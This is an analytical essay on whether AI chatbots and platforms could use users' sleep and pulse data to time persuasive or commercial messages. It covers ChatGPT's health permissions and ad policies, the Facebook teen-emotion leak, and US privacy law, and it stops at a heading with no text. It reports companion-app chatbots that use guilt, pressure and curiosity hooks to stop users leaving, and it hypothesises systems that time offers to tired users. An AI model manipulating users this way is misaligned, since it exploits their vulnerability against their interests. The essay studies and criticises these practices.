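In *Biosignal-adaptive platforms*, Nadj, Maedche and colleagues (2026) searched journals and conferences, mostly in information systems, for research on markets and online platforms that adapt to users' body signals in real time. Only three of the 2,831 results described such a system.

One of the three systems, designed for online shopping, used a cap of electrodes to estimate mental load from brain activity every six seconds. If at least two of the last three estimates were high, the system highlighted a recommended product in green. This was meant to help shoppers who had too many options, but a shop could use the same design to recommend its most profitable product when customers were least able to compare it with the others. The study didn't test whether the highlighting reduced overload or increased sales.

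The other two systems were games. In an auction game, a higher pulse made the task harder, which taught players to stay calm when making financial decisions. In a game for live streaming, the audience's average pulse changed the strength of the player's enemies. Both show that software can respond to a pulse within seconds, but neither used it to persuade anyone.

Some experiments outside this review measured whether adaptation improved a user's experience. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026), people looked at AI-generated images while a 64-electrode cap recorded their brain activity. If the signals suggested dissatisfaction, the system refined the image further. Average satisfaction was higher than with the baseline versions. A seller could in principle reword an offer in the same way until the customer's reaction improved, but few shoppers would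 wear such a cap.

The results are less clear for conversations. In *Empathetic Conversational Agents* (2025), which used brain and body signals to make a digital character more empathetic, people's HRV and skin conductance differed between conversations with the empathetic character and those with a neutral one. Skin conductance suggested greater arousal with the empathetic character, but that arousal could have been pleasant or unpleasant. In the ring study by Shimgekar and colleagues, people's mood improved by about the same amount during conversations whether or not the chatbot had ring data.

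The ring study also shows how a system could wrongly estimate the effect of its messages. Participants' hearts beat about 76 times a minute during the conversations, compared with about 80 in the hour before and the hour after. Software that used only pulse data might classify the difference as a calming effect of the chatbot, but the pulse may have been lower just because people were sitting still while they chatted. Shimgekar and colleagues don't attribute the difference to the chatbot.

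### Does personal information make a language model more persuasive?

Researchers have done much more work on personal information that stays the same during a conversation, such as age, education and political views, than on body signals. The best-known positive result comes from a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and his colleagues, in which GPT-4 had basic information about its debate opponents. The odds that people moved towards GPT-4's side were 81.2 per cent higher than in the comparison group. Odds of 1.81 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 64 per cent, so other papers describe GPT-4 as winning roughly two-thirds of the time.

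According to Wei and colleagues, the 81.2 per cent figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had from being better at arguing. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) instead presents it as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and says researchers agree that personalisation is decisive. The paper's own experiment can't isolate the effect of personalisation, because every persuasive text was personalised and only the control group's neutral texts were not.

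In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that giving the model information about the user increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 percentage points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) across all their studies and methods. No method added more than one point. Each extra piece of information in the model's argument was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points, so knowing about the user added roughly as much as one or two more facts about the topic. Instructing the model to concentrate on information raised the total effect from about 8.3 points to 10.6.

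Newer work on personalised persuasion is inconclusive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. Its explanation is that the people who created the messages in the second study were more like the recipients. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation, and noted that most research tested a single fixed message. The effect of personalisation probably depends on what the model knows, whether that information is relevant to the topic, and how good the generic message is.

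The effect in the Wei study looks surprisingly large. A shift of 0.57 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is 9.5 per cent of the scale's length, about 22 times the 0.43 percentage points that Hackenburg and colleagues found for personal information. Body signals could be more useful than a profile because they change during the conversation, and people may be easier to persuade on everyday opinions than on politics. But small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. The lower end of the confidence interval, 0.06 points, is only 1 per cent of the scale, much closer to the results for personal information.

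## Commercial reasons to use a person's state, and past cases

Even a small gain in persuasion can be worth money to a company that makes offers to millions of people. In *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), the law professor Ryan Calo explained why sellers might look for that gain in the timing of an offer. He built on Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who argued in 1999 that companies will exploit consumers' predictable mistakes, such as seeing $9.99 as closer to $9 than to $10. Companies have a competitive reason to do this, because one that refuses can lose business to its rivals.

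Calo argued that companies can influence customers more precisely through phones and websites than with a tactic like a $9.99 price, which works the same way on every customer at every hour. They can record what each customer does, design everything the customer sees, and choose when to approach. In his example, someone trying not to snack between meals gets a text from the nearest doughnut shop when they are least likely to resist.

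A company could find such moments without any psychological theory. On Calo's account, it would learn how a customer usually behaves, pick out the occasions when the customer did something unusual that made the company money, and look for what they had in common. Suppose a customer normally compares several hotels but has four times booked the first one shown, always after eleven at night. The company could send its next offer at half past eleven without knowing why that works. A contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which action works best in which circumstances, does something similar automatically, and a sleep record would give it another input.

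Calo's evidence included research on willpower as a limited resource, which later replications put in doubt. His argument doesn't depend on that research, because his method needs only a regular pattern in a customer's behaviour, whatever the cause. He accepted that exploiting customers' biases had so far brought companies only marginal gains.

In 2013, the marketing firm PHD claimed that women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and advised advertisers to target these "prime vulnerability moments". *Making Vulnerability* (Tseng, 2025) describes the outrage that followed. PHD based its advice on the day and time, so a woman would have seen the advertisements on Monday morning regardless of how she felt.

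### Facebook and the emotions of teenagers

In 2017, the newspaper The Australian obtained a 23-page Facebook document about users as young as 14. Two of the company's Australian executives wrote it, reportedly for a pitch to a major bank (SFist, 2017). According to The Australian, as quoted in Press Gazette, Facebook could monitor posts, pictures and online activity in real time to work out when young people felt "stressed", "anxious", "useless" or a "failure". The document also covered interest in body confidence and losing weight, according to IAPP's *Leak reveals Facebook ad campaign targeting teens' emotional states*.

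According to SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017), Facebook confirmed that the document was real and said it was investigating a "process failure". But it denied offering tools to target people by their emotional state. It said a researcher had used anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had ever used the analysis to target advertisements.

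Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2017 and became its global head of public policy, contradicted this before a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, she said Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared that information with advertisers, because people who feel bad about themselves are more likely to buy something. She said that a girl deleting a selfie was treated as a good time to sell her a beauty product. Wynn-Williams named no advertiser or campaign in her answer. Meta, Facebook's parent company, dismissed her testimony as false.

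The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this story than for others:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What is disputed or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook analysed young users' emotions | Facebook confirmed the document and acknowledged the analysis | Any public test of whether it identified the emotions correctly |
| Facebook offered advertisers a way to target those moments | The reported pitch to a bank; Wynn-Williams's testimony | Facebook said it had no such tool |
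| Advertisers used it | Wynn-Williams's general description | Facebook denied it; no named campaign or sales figures |

Later accounts have sometimes blurred these distinctions. Gizmodo's *Facebook Handed Over Data on 'Insecure' and 'Overwhelmed' Teenagers to Advertisers* presented the targeting of teenagers by advertisers as a worrying implication of the leak. Two years later, *Online Manipulation* (2019) reported as fact that Facebook let advertisers target vulnerable teenagers when they felt worthless. The public evidence doesn't establish that this happened, though Wynn-Williams may be right that it did.

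### Companion apps and the goodbye

Researchers have better evidence about companion apps, which offer AI friends and romantic partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. Users said goodbye in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations across the three datasets, and were more likely to do so in longer conversations.

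To audit six popular apps, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app. Five of the apps used guilt, pressure or another emotional tactic in 374 of their 1,000 replies. The rates were 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this.

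The audit can't show whether the companies planned these replies. Some of the apps host large numbers of characters, many made by users. A model playing a possessive lover may beg the user to stay because such characters do so in fiction. Still, the result for Flourish suggests that developers can avoid these replies.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies and could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

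| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
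| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

The hint kept people in the chat about six times as long as the neutral farewell did. They stayed out of curiosity, and the researchers found no sign that enjoyment explained the extra time after any of the replies. Some people wrote back mainly to object. Of 250 participants who sent at least one more message after an emotional reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

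All these replies were triggered by a sentence the user had typed, which is far easier to detect than tiredness and requires no sensor or health permission. The experiment also varied only the message, not when it was sent. It therefore shows that emotional appeals can delay someone who is trying to leave, but not that they work better at a goodbye than at other times, or that body data would make them more effective.

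### Advertising in ChatGPT and Meta AI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising "a last resort" in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Last resort to reality*. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Adults on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan may see a labelled ad below a reply or while ChatGPT generates an image, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI says advertisers can't see conversations or influence ChatGPT's answers.

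OpenAI chooses ChatGPT ads mainly by what the user is discussing. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model works out what the user wants over several messages, and the system then runs an auction among advertisers. If ad personalisation is on, OpenAI can also use past chats and memories. Advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses and phone numbers and target the people on a list if more than 25,000 match ChatGPT accounts, according to The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей, которые загружают рекламодатели*. A mattress company could use such a list to reach people who had bought sleep aids, but the list wouldn't show who had slept badly last night.

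This system gives OpenAI one good reason not to use a user's physical state, because an advertisement for suitcases beside a question about packing is likely to sell well whether or not the user is tired. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* reports that Samantha Jacobson, an OpenAI advertising executive, made a similar argument at an industry event, saying that "knowing who the person is, I think matters less".

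But a user can reveal both an aim and a state in one sentence, such as "I'm exhausted and need a holiday". OpenAI says it selects advertisements partly by their expected "outcomes". If those include clicks, the system could learn to favour tired users, much as the bandit in the earlier example did, but from what they write instead of a sleep record. OpenAI has not said that this happens, and it says it doesn't use synced health data to target advertising.

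OpenAI also keeps advertisements away from conversations about personal health, mental health and politics. Its *Ad policies* extend this to certain conversations involving hardship or "emotional vulnerability". To apply that rule, OpenAI's software has to judge whether someone seems vulnerable, which a manipulative seller would also want to know. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* counted four revisions to the rules between March and August 2026, including one in April that ended the default block on advertisements near medical advice. A request for help with a job letter isn't a health conversation, so the health rule alone wouldn't block advertisements to a user who made that request after four hours of sleep.

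EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI* reports that Health in ChatGPT has been available on the Free and Go plans since July, so an account that shows advertisements can now also have connected health data. However, the advertisements OpenAI describes appear only while the user is using ChatGPT, and the dots that can text their owners are for Pro subscribers, who see no advertisements. OpenAI would have to change its products to text someone the holiday offer on the evening after a short night's sleep.

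Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. In October 2025, it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise the posts and advertisements they see on its other services, such as Facebook and Instagram. Someone who talked to the chatbot about hiking might later see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about health for this. A company that can use a conversation hours later, in another app, has more choice over when to advertise than one that shows advertisements only beside the chatbot's replies.

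### Subscriptions and shopping

Subscriptions give a company less reason to time other firms' offers to a user's state, because a subscriber pays the same fee after a bad night's sleep as after a good one. Anthropic has said that Claude will stay ad-free because conversations should be a "place to think", according to *ChatGPT Begins Testing Ads While Keeping Answers Independent and Conversations Private*.

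Even without advertising, a subscription company has a reason to influence users, because it wants them to upgrade and not cancel. A tired user might be easier to talk out of cancelling. In their companion-app audit, De Freitas and colleagues didn't list Replika or Character.ai among the apps with advertisements, but they found that both often used emotional appeals to stop users leaving.

A company that takes a fee on each sale has a more direct interest in the moment when someone decides to buy. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let US users buy from some sellers inside ChatGPT and charged the seller a fee for each purchase. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote in January 2026 that users might soon be able to ask an advertisement questions before buying, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business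 Model*. Such an advertisement could respond each time the user hesitated, and an estimate of the user's state might help determine whether it kept trying to make the sale. But people who buy something late at night and regret it may return it, so a seller who has to pay for returns could lose money on such sales.

### The cost of lost trust

In the earlier invented example, an unreliable tiredness detector produced 15 extra sales per 1,000 offers. If the chatbot company earned $20 on each sale, it would gain $300. If each user who left would otherwise have brought in $100, losing three people in every 1,000 because of the offers would cancel that gain.

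A scandal could also make other users disconnect their health data or never connect it. Many are already cautious. In an April survey that EMARKETER cites, 34 per cent of people who used ChatGPT for health had never uploaded health information to it. A company that wants health to be a major part of its product therefore has a strong commercial reason not to use sleep records to sell holidays.

That reason is weaker if users can't tell what the company is doing. In the companion-app experiments, the most effective reply had no detectable effect on people's intention to stop using the app, although they rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. An advertisement timed to follow a night of little sleep would look like any other. Users would probably learn about the timing only from a leak, an investigation or a former employee, as they did with Facebook's document.

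No chatbot is publicly known to have used connected health data to time a commercial message. But ChatGPT has offered both advertising and health connections to large numbers of people only since July 2026, and a user who sees an advertisement after a bad night's sleep can't tell whether the timing was a coincidence. Martin (2022) argues in *Manipulation, Privacy, & Choice* that regulation shouldn't depend on catching a company manipulating someone. She would regulate any firm that knows a person's weaknesses and has access to their decision-making, to ensure that its interests align with that person's.

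## Permissions, company promises and technical controls

The user with the job offer can control their sleep record in the Oura app, on the iPhone and in ChatGPT. ChatGPT has separate settings for using the record in replies, forming memories and training models. Most of these settings control who receives the data and do much less to limit what a company does with it afterwards.

### What each permission covers

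iPhone users grant access to each type of data separately, and Apple doesn't tell apps about refusals, so an app that requests heart rate and receives nothing can't determine whether the user refused or has no readings. On Android, Health Connect normally lets an app read records going back only 30 days before the user first gave permission, and the user has to agree separately to anything older. Reading data in the background requires another permission. Without it, an app can read last night's sleep data when the user opens the app, but can't check whether the user slept badly while the app is closed.

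Phone permissions let users choose which data an app can read, but not what the app can use it for. If a user shares sleep data with a chatbot to train for a marathon, the chatbot can also use that data in a conversation about a job.

ChatGPT has a separate permission for using the record. OpenAI lists four settings for Health: "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions". It marks the last as an elevated risk. Looking up a night's sleep is presumably a read action, so someone who wants ChatGPT to ask every time would need "Always ask".

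OpenAI adds further checks when ChatGPT might pass health information to someone else, for example by sending a training plan to a running partner. ChatGPT checks that the user asked for this and may request confirmation. OpenAI also has testers try to defeat these safeguards. But the safeguards protect against disclosure to other people, so they don't apply when ChatGPT uses a user's sleep record to decide what to tell that user.

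Memory and model training have separate switches, so turning one off doesn't turn off the other. Locked chats, which OpenAI introduced in October, could easily give users a false sense of security. They hide a conversation behind a PIN, but they don't change how long OpenAI keeps it or whether OpenAI can use it to improve models.

According to OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), a limited number of the company's staff and contractors might also look at the data to improve the safety of its models, unless the user has opted out.

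### From asking every time to asking rarely

In January, OpenAI presented the separate Health space as a privacy feature. Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* quotes the company as saying that ChatGPT would suggest moving health conversations there for additional protection. Other companies' apps were off by default in the Health space. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, users who had already connected an app to ChatGPT had to give it permission again before it could work in Health.

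When OpenAI removed the separation in July, it instead required ChatGPT to ask by default before using connected data to personalise a reply. The user could agree once or choose to always allow it.

On 14 September, OpenAI changed that default so that new connections follow the user's general setting for plugins, the add-ons that link ChatGPT to other services. That setting is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user has changed it, so ChatGPT can use the sleep record whenever it determines that the record is relevant, without the user's approval each time. OpenAI said that more than 70 per cent of Health users had already chosen to stop the permission requests.

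| Date | Where ChatGPT can use connected data | Does it ask first? | Can conversations that use the data train models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | In the Health space | The user connects each source there | No |
| July 2026 | In any conversation | Yes, unless the user chooses "always" | No, whatever the user's training setting |
| September 2026 | In any conversation | Not by default for new connections | No, whatever the user's training setting |
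| Late November 2026, according to press reports | In any conversation | Not by default for new connections | Yes, if the user's training setting allows it |

The 70 per cent figure is better evidence for this change than OpenAI's earlier figure was for ending the separate space, because these users had made a choice about permission. But they chose while a request was interrupting them, and "always" was the quickest way to prevent another. Up to 30 per cent had kept the requests. New users who would prefer the requests now have to know that the setting exists and find it.

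The request also let people know when ChatGPT was about to use their health data. Under the July default, the job-offer user would have seen a request to use that data for a reply about a letter. Under the September default, they might find out about its use only if the reply mentioned their sleep.

### The training promise

At the July launch, OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models, the general models behind ChatGPT, on connected records or on conversations that used those records. The promise applied "regardless of the model-training setting" and was still on the help page in early November.

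By late November, the rule for conversations had apparently changed. Infobae, citing the help page, reported that a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" controls whether OpenAI may use conversations that mention Health data, and content derived from that data, to improve its models. Sada El-Balad described the same rule in its report on the 19 November expansion. Both said OpenAI still excludes the synced records from training.

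Excluding the records from training protects less than it seems to, because ChatGPT's replies can repeat what the records contain. Users who don't want OpenAI to train on those replies can turn the setting off.

OpenAI's privacy notice dated 29 June, which the company was still publishing in mid-November, says only that "by default" it doesn't use connected data, or conversations with the health feature enabled, to improve its foundation models. This is weaker than the July promise because a default can have exceptions. In late November, TechRadar referred to an updated notice and said that users could control whether OpenAI trained on their conversations and memories. All three reports therefore suggest that training now depends on the user's setting. None of them says whether OpenAI can also train on conversations people had before the change, while the company was promising not to.

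The promise about advertising has also become less clear. OpenAI first said it would not use health conversations, memories and files from the separate space for advertisements, or show advertisements there. In July it ruled out targeting based on connected data and conversations that used the data, but didn't mention memories. In the November reports, the promise covers only synced data. OpenAI may still exclude those conversations and the memories formed from them, but users can't rely on that unless it says so.

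The June notice states that OpenAI doesn't sell users' personal data, but it doesn't mention targeting advertisements. A company can keep that promise and still use the data for advertising, for example by showing tired users a holiday offer without telling the holiday company who they are.

OpenAI can change these terms by publishing a new version, and says it may email users about important changes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, drew attention to this in July in *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), which quotes a warning from the website Startup Fortune that the company can update its terms at any time. The changes in September and November show that the warning was reasonable, at least for defaults and training.

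### What remains after disconnecting

OpenAI promises to delete the synced copy within 30 days when a user disconnects Apple Health inside ChatGPT. In that promise, it doesn't mention users who only turn off ChatGPT's access in the iPhone's settings. Turning off access there should stop new readings from arriving, but disconnecting in ChatGPT as well would be safer.

Conversations and memories can remain after the synced data is deleted, so a user who wants to remove as much as possible has to disconnect the source, delete the conversations and then check the saved memories. When a parent turns Health off for a teenager's linked account, OpenAI also deletes the synced data but leaves the chats.

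None of this would undo training. If OpenAI has already used a conversation to improve a model, deleting the conversation won't remove what the model learned from it. One person's sleep figures are unlikely to have much effect on a model trained on vast amounts of text. A greater concern would be a small program trained on that person's data, such as the voice classifier described earlier.

### Apple's and Google's rules for apps

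OpenAI also has to follow the rules of the companies whose phones supply the data. Apple's App Review Guidelines (November 2025) bar apps from using health and fitness data for advertising, marketing or similar data mining, except to improve health management or for health research with permission. "Marketing" covers more than "targeting ads", so ChatGPT would probably break Apple's rule if it used an Apple Health sleep record to choose an evening for a holiday offer, even if OpenAI called the offer a recommendation and not an advertisement.

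Apple's guidelines do allow an app to use health data to give its user a direct benefit, such as a cheaper insurance premium. A seller might claim that a discount offered after a bad night's sleep is such a benefit. That would be a very broad reading of the exception, but its scope depends heavily on how Apple interprets it.

In the same version, Apple began to require apps to say clearly when they share personal data with another company's AI, and to get explicit permission first. The rule covers, for example, a sleep-tracking app that sends users' records to OpenAI for analysis, but it adds little for ChatGPT itself, since OpenAI is both the app's developer and the AI company.

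Google's rules for apps that read Health Connect data, as they stood in 2025, forbid using the data to serve advertisements, selling it to data brokers or using it to decide whether someone can have a loan. They also limit its use to features users can see in the app. An app that secretly used sleep data to time its sales messages would have trouble meeting that condition.

Apple and Google can remove an app that breaks these rules, which is a serious threat to any company that depends on phones. But they mainly review the app, while decisions about what the chatbot says and when may be made on OpenAI's servers. Neither company is likely to notice a hidden rule for timing messages unless somebody reports it.

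### Anthropic's and Google's promises

Anthropic's terms for Claude resemble OpenAI's original ones. MacRumors reported in January that users must opt in and choose exactly what to share, and that they can withdraw access at any time. It also reported that Anthropic says it doesn't train models on health data. MacRumors didn't report how Anthropic treats a conversation in which Claude quotes the data, which matters in light of OpenAI's November change. Claude has no ads, so Anthropic has less need for a promise about ad targeting.

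Google earns most of its money from advertising and also runs a health coach for people who wear its trackers. When it bought Fitbit, a wearables maker, it promised not to use Fitbit health and wellness data for Google ads. European regulators made this a binding condition of the purchase in the European Economic Area for ten years from 2021, with a possible extension. Google therefore can't drop the promise there on its own, as it could with an ordinary privacy policy. But the promise covers only advertising, so it doesn't stop a health coach from using data about a poor night's sleep to decide when to make other kinds of suggestions.

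### What a ban on training and ad targeting still allows

Suppose OpenAI keeps its promises about the synced sleep record to the letter. It could still use the record in many ways that might influence the user:

| What ChatGPT might do after the short night | Does the promise on training and advertising rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Show a holiday advertisement because of the sleep record | Yes |
| Suggest a paid ChatGPT plan that evening | Unclear, because it depends on what counts as an advertisement |
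| Recommend one hotel instead of another when asked | No, unless the recommendation is a paid placement |
| Use a warmer tone that keeps the user talking | No |
| Suggest waiting until morning to answer the employer | No |

People connect their data to get help like postponing the job letter, so a rule against adapting replies to health data would forbid support along with manipulation. OpenAI instead allows itself to use the data "to provide our Services to you", which covers almost anything that ChatGPT does. No company has published a rule on which adaptations to a tired user are acceptable.

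The question has become more practical since dots gained the ability to pay for things. *Mga note ng pag-release*, OpenAI's Filipino-language release notes, describes a wallet introduced on 13 November for US Pro subscribers. A dot can find a hotel, then pay for it once the user has reviewed the seller, items and total and approved the purchase with a check such as Face ID. This protects well against purchases the user never wanted. But Face ID only confirms who is approving the purchase and doesn't check whether they are thinking clearly, and users couldn't learn from the seller, items or total why the dot suggested the hotel that evening. OpenAI hasn't said that dots use sleep data to time such suggestions.

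### Company rules on manipulation

Rules for model behaviour cover some of what companies' promises about data do not. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI said that the assistant must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, for example by manipulating them psychologically or concealing relevant facts. It also said that the assistant should not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. A model that followed these rules would not press a tired user to buy a more expensive plan.

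Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out influencing people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational judgement. It also says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Waiting until a user had slept badly before trying to persuade them would fail that test. Anthropic also bars businesses that build on Claude from instructing it to manipulate users against their own interests, for instance through false urgency.

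OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid its customers to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. A travel company that built a sales assistant on an OpenAI model and aimed it at exhausted people would violate these policies. But the policies don't apply to what OpenAI does with its own products.

A more basic gap is that the rules for models apply to what a language model writes, but not to the separate software that may decide when to send it. A contextual bandit that had learned to send offers after bad nights of sleep could choose the evening and then prompt the model to write a polite, accurate message about a hotel. The model wouldn't have manipulated anyone, and might not even have received the sleep record. To close this gap, a company would have to apply its manipulation rules to the whole system, including the software that schedules messages and ranks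 offers.

### Keeping the data on the phone

If the sleep record never left the phone, OpenAI would have no copy to misuse. The News International's *Is sharing health data with ChatGPT worth the risk?* points out that connected data have already left Apple's systems, whatever ChatGPT's permission settings. It says that on iOS 27, Apple's assistant Siri can answer many health questions on the phone itself and uses Private Cloud Compute for others, sending Apple's servers only the information needed for the question.

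Small models may be good enough for part of this work. Tan and colleagues built their sleep adviser partly to run locally, and their smallest version has 0.8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Stored at four bits each, they would take up about 0.4 gigabytes, which is little for a modern phone. Medical students rated its advice 4.99 out of 5 for safety and 4.06 for overall quality. However, it writes sleep reports in a fixed format, and a model that size would probably struggle to advise well on a job offer.

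Processing data on the phone keeps it confidential but doesn't prevent manipulation. The software could still send a sales message when the user is having a bad evening. It could also keep every reading on the phone and send the company only a conclusion such as "tired today", which would be enough for the holiday seller to act on.

### Showing users when body data are in use

Based on their experiment with the persuasive chatbot, Wei and colleagues recommend that systems show when body data are available and when a reply uses them, offer a mode that actually excludes the data, and keep a record that others can inspect.

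They suggest that the sign should describe where the data go, not the system's guess about the user. Software can check a statement like "This reply used last night's sleep record", whereas "You seem tired" is an inference that may be wrong and might itself influence someone who felt fine. Users could open a more detailed explanation if they wanted one, so that the sign didn't interrupt every reply.

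The early-November help page describes a confirmation when ChatGPT saves a change to the user's health profile, but no similar notice when it reads a sleep record. Adding that notice should be fairly simple, because the software has to fetch the record and can log that it did so. It is harder to know whether the record changed the reply, and asking ChatGPT isn't a reliable way to find out.

### A mode without sensing

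Wei and colleagues would create a mode without sensing by removing both the readings and any instructions to act on them. People should also be able to switch to this mode during a conversation and keep the rest of the service.

ChatGPT's temporary chats come close. Since August, they have by default used no memories, custom instructions or plugins, so ChatGPT shouldn't be able to look up the user's sleep in one. But the user also loses access to their calendar and email, and can't change the personalisation setting once the chat has begun. Choosing "Always ask" for Health and refusing each request would keep the other services available, but would interrupt the user more often.

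Neither option hides the user's wording, voice or local time from the chatbot. In August, OpenAI made ChatGPT better at tracking users' local time, so it may detect that a message was sent at 2 a.m. A mode that fully turned off sensing would have to stop the system from using these cues to estimate the user's state, and users could not easily check that it did.

### Audit logs

The log that Wei and colleagues propose would list which body signals were available, when the model received them and which instructions for adapting to them were active. An investigator could use it to find out whether ChatGPT had the sleep record when it recommended a hotel.

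A bandit algorithm has no written instruction to exploit tired people, so the log would also need to include what the software was set to increase and which data it could use. An entry such as "target: sales; inputs: hour, sleep" would reveal more than any single message.

Logs create their own privacy problem, because a detailed record of someone's health data is another copy of that data. A company could record that the model received a sleep figure without storing the figure, and still delete the readings within 30 days. But an investigator could not then reproduce the conversation exactly.

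### Changing only the health data

A paired test could show whether the data change the chatbot's reply. The tester sends the same request twice, changing only the sleep record, which shows four hours in one version and seven in the other. Luo and colleagues used a similar design when they gave models the same words in a neutral and a frustrated voice.

Because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, one pair proves nothing. Suppose the assistant recommends the most expensive hotel in 10 per cent of replies after a normal night and 15 per cent after a short one. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the approximate number of replies for each version is:

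7.84 × [(0.10 × 0.90) + (0.15 × 0.85)] / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

If the share doubled to 20 per cent, about 200 replies for each version would be enough. Software can collect that many in about a day, far more cheaply than researchers could recruit people for an experiment.

A good assistant should sometimes treat a tired person differently, so a difference in its replies wouldn't prove that anything was wrong. Testers would need to decide beforehand which changes were acceptable. Advice to sleep on a decision could be acceptable, but recommending a more expensive hotel or inventing a deadline would not be. Testers should also compare two sets of replies based on identical sleep records to find out how often a difference of that size appears by chance.

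Outsiders could run such tests on ChatGPT without OpenAI's help, because people can type sleep records into Apple Health by hand. Testing the timing of messages would take longer. A team with 68 test accounts, each given one invented short night a week, would need ten weeks to collect 680. It would probably need more accounts, because nights from the same account tend to resemble one another.

Test accounts could also miss a system that had learned the habits of particular customers. If the software sent late offers only to people who had previously bought something after a bad night's sleep, a new account with no purchases would never receive one. The company could test for this by rerunning the software on real customers' histories with the sleep records swapped, but outsiders would need access to its logs to do the same.

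## United States law on health data held by chatbots

In the United States, the legal protection for health information depends largely on who holds it. Federal law strictly limits what a hospital can do with a patient's pulse readings, but it restricts OpenAI much less in how it uses readings from a smart ring. OpenAI has made its own promises about a user's sleep record, but it can change them by publishing new terms.

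### A hospital record that a patient exports

Suppose the user with the job offer once had a sleep study in a hospital and now sends the results to ChatGPT. The main federal medical privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the clearinghouses that process their bills, together known as covered entities. It also applies to their business associates, the companies that handle patients' information for them. Under HIPAA, the hospital generally can't sell the results, or use them to market another company's products, without the user's written permission.

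According to the Department of Health and Human Services, HIPAA stops protecting a copy of a patient's record once it reaches an app the patient chose, unless the app's maker is a covered entity or a business associate. OpenAI is neither when it offers ChatGPT to the public, so HIPAA doesn't apply to a record that a hospital sends to ChatGPT at a patient's request. The hospital isn't liable for what OpenAI does with the copy, and it generally can't refuse to send it over doubts about the app's security. If the hospital provided the chatbot to its patients, the chatbot's maker would be a business associate and HIPAA would still apply.

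The ring's readings never had HIPAA protection, because the user bought the ring and no hospital or insurer was involved.

A new federal rule will make it easier to move records into apps. HHS published it on 19 November 2026, and healthcare providers must comply with most of it by 19 July 2027 (National Law Review, *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy*, 2026). Providers will have 15 days to answer a patient's request for records, half the current limit, and must send the records through a "personal health application" if they can readily do so. The definition covers apps whose information is "managed, shared, and controlled by or primarily for the individual" (National Law Review, *HHS Finalizes Long-Awaited HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*, 2026).

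DLA Piper's *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes To Right Of Access* (2026) reports that HHS gave no examples of qualifying products but did say that HIPAA doesn't apply to these apps. In *HHS Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (2026), Mayer Brown expects some apps sold directly to consumers to meet the definition. Whether or not ChatGPT meets it, the rule gives OpenAI no new privacy duties. The rule could therefore get the user's sleep study to ChatGPT sooner without adding any protection for it there.

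### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

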